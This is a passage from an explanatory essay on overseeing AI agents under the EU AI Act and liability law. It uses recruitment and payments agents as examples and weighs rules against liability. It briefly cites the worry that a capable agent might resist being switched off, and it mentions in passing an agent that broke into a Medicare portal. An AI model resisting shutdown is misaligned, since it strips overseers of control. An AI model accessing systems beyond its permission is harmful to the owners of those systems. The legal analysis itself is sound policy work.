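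| 14(3) | Oversight measures suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context; the provider builds them in or specifies them for the deployer | An agent that rejects people on its own needs stronger safeguards than one that only ranks them |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and detect anomalies | The recruiter can see a sudden rise in rejections of older applicants |
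| 14(4)(b) | Overseers remain aware of automation bias | The recruiter judges some applications before seeing the agent's score |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60 per cent chance of success |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter can invite an applicant whom the agent rejected |
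| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A button stops further rejections and keeps the waiting applications |
| 14(5) | For certain systems that identify people biometrically, two qualified people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it | Not applicable to the recruitment agent |

Only paragraph 5 of *Article 14* requires an approval gate by default. It allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where requiring two confirmations is disproportionate under EU or national law.

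### Can limits set in advance satisfy Article 14?

Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14. They match 14(4)(a) with readable trajectories, 14(4)(c) with limits expressed as reasons, and 14(4)(d) and (e) with the ability to revise limits and triggers that call in a person. Paragraph 3 also supports their argument, since it allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system.

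But paragraph 4 also concerns what a person can do in a particular situation, and improving a rule for future applicants doesn't reverse a rejection already made. The match with 14(4)(d) and (e) therefore depends on the triggers, which bring a person back to intervene. Even with well-chosen limits, the recruitment agent would probably fail Article 14 if nobody could overrule a rejection or stop the agent. Limits can reduce how often a person needs to intervene, but they can't replace the power to do so.

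A system that relied only on live intervention might also fail to comply, because the Act requires oversight to be effective. Suppose the agent rejects 5,000 applicants a day and one recruiter has a stop button. If the recruiter can't tell when to press it, the provider and deployer may need to limit in advance what the agent can do. This argument rests on the word "effectively", and courts can't test it until the duties apply. *Regulating AI Agents* is more pessimistic and describes the Act's approach to oversight as ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

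### Who has the duty

Article 14 puts its duties on the provider, who has to supply a system that people can oversee. Article 26 requires the deployer to do the overseeing. Reed and colleagues summarise the deployer's duties as follows:

- Use the system according to the provider's instructions.
- Assign competent people to oversee it.
- Ensure the quality of the input data.
- Monitor the system and keep its logs.
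- Suspend its use if there is reason to think it may create a risk.

They regard most of these as duties to take care, which a company can meet even if harm occurs. The duty to suspend is stricter because the company must act as soon as it has reason to suspect a risk.

Neither article mentions a policy like the one for payments. Baum and colleagues think the deployer could be responsible for writing one under Article 26, as part of the measures it takes to use the system properly, while the provider would have to build a system that can follow it. They leave open whether providers should also supply default limits.

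A deployer can also legally become a provider, which brings heavier duties. Under Article 25, this happens if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, and Baum and his co-authors think it is unclear whether writing detailed limits would count as such a modification. It can also happen if the deployer gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not previously high-risk. If the payments company let its invoice agent sort job applications, the company could become responsible for the design of a system it had bought.

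This division of duties works only if each party has the information it needs. Reed and colleagues argue that in practice none of them does, because the model's developer doesn't know how customers will use it, the firm that turns it into a product doesn't know each customer's plans, and the customer doesn't know which weaknesses the other two have found. They suggest that regulators require customers to demand this information in their contracts, as UK outsourcing rules already do for financial firms. The payments company could ask for advance notice of new model versions, a list of known failures and access to the logs after an incident.

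### Law that already applies

An agent that is not high-risk must still comply with other laws. For example, an email about invoices from a supplier who is a sole trader may contain personal data, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects. Reed and colleagues find no basis in the GDPR for a company to escape responsibility by arguing that its agent acted on its own. The company decided to use an agent that makes such choices, so the law treats the choices as the company's.

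The paper gives the example of the Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to the paper, the authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defense. The paper concludes that a policy for reviewing an agent's decisions can't be enough, and that the company must also use technical means to restrict what the agent may decide.

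On other points they want more live oversight. People should have access to an agent's logs while it runs, and the regulator should use AI systems to monitor companies' agents in real time. Their proposal therefore combines limits in advance with software fast enough to monitor the agents as they act. The regulator would have to test this software too, as a company tests its own screen.

### Why penalties have to reach people

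Companies usually control human agents by rewarding them, monitoring them and punishing misconduct. Kolt doubts that any of these methods transfers easily to AI agents. A bonus doesn't motivate software that has no desire for money. Building in that desire could give the agent a reason to work against its user, which is the problem bonuses are supposed to solve. An agent's mistakes also often come from a lack of competence rather than a lack of motivation.

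Fines, imprisonment and a bad reputation fail for the same reason. The company can switch the agent off, but that may be expensive if the business depends on it, and Kolt notes that a capable agent might resist. He shares the objections to monitoring based on speed and scale, and adds that monitoring identifies problems without preventing or punishing them. That is true if monitoring only means gathering information, but a clerk who can cancel a payment during a ten-minute hold can prevent a problem.

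A penalty therefore has to fall on a person or company that can change how the agent works. A fine for the leak might lead the payments company to filter the agent's emails. If the provider's settings caused the leak and the company can't change them, the provider should be fined too.

### Rules beforehand or liability afterwards

Legislators have to decide how much to rely on such penalties and how much to prescribe precautions. The economist Steven Shavell compares the two in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). If a company has to pay for all the harm it causes, it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Safety rules are useful mainly when this reasoning doesn't hold. Shavell considers four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system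 costs to administer.

Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator has to supervise careful companies too. Liability also often makes better use of what companies know. The payments company knows its invoices and suppliers far better than a regulator does, and a legal limit of 2,000 euros per payment would be too strict for some companies and too loose for others. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators can learn enough about each use of an agent to prescribe the right precautions, and expect that companies may have to devise their own.

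Guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, urge financial institutions to apply controls in proportion to their risk exposure and the scale and nature of their AI use, according to The Business Times. The separate Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime Framework gives more detail on how to authorise an agent's actions, record them and escalate them to a person. It addresses agents directly, while the EU wrote the AI Act before agents were in wide use. A bank can use the framework to choose its own limits but has to be able to justify them.

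The other two factors favour rules. Suppose a small firm with assets of 100,000 euros uses an agent that has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing 1 million euros of harm. A safeguard that costs 20,000 euros a year would remove the risk, and it is worth buying because it would prevent an expected 50,000 euros of harm a year. But the firm can lose no more than its 100,000 euros, so its own expected loss is only 5,000 euros a year, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it no financial reason to buy the safeguard. A rule could require the safeguard, or enough insurance to cover the harm.

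A company that can afford to pay may still expect that nobody will trace the harm to it. Suppose the payments agent leaks prices once a year, each leak costs a supplier 40,000 euros, and a filter that would prevent it costs 15,000. If suppliers discover the source of one leak in four, the company would pay an average of 10,000 euros a year, less than the filter costs. Supplier A depends on the company to report the harm, like the agency whose Medicare portal OpenAI's agent broke into. Unless the law requires the company to keep logs and report leaks, A may never find out why it lost the order.
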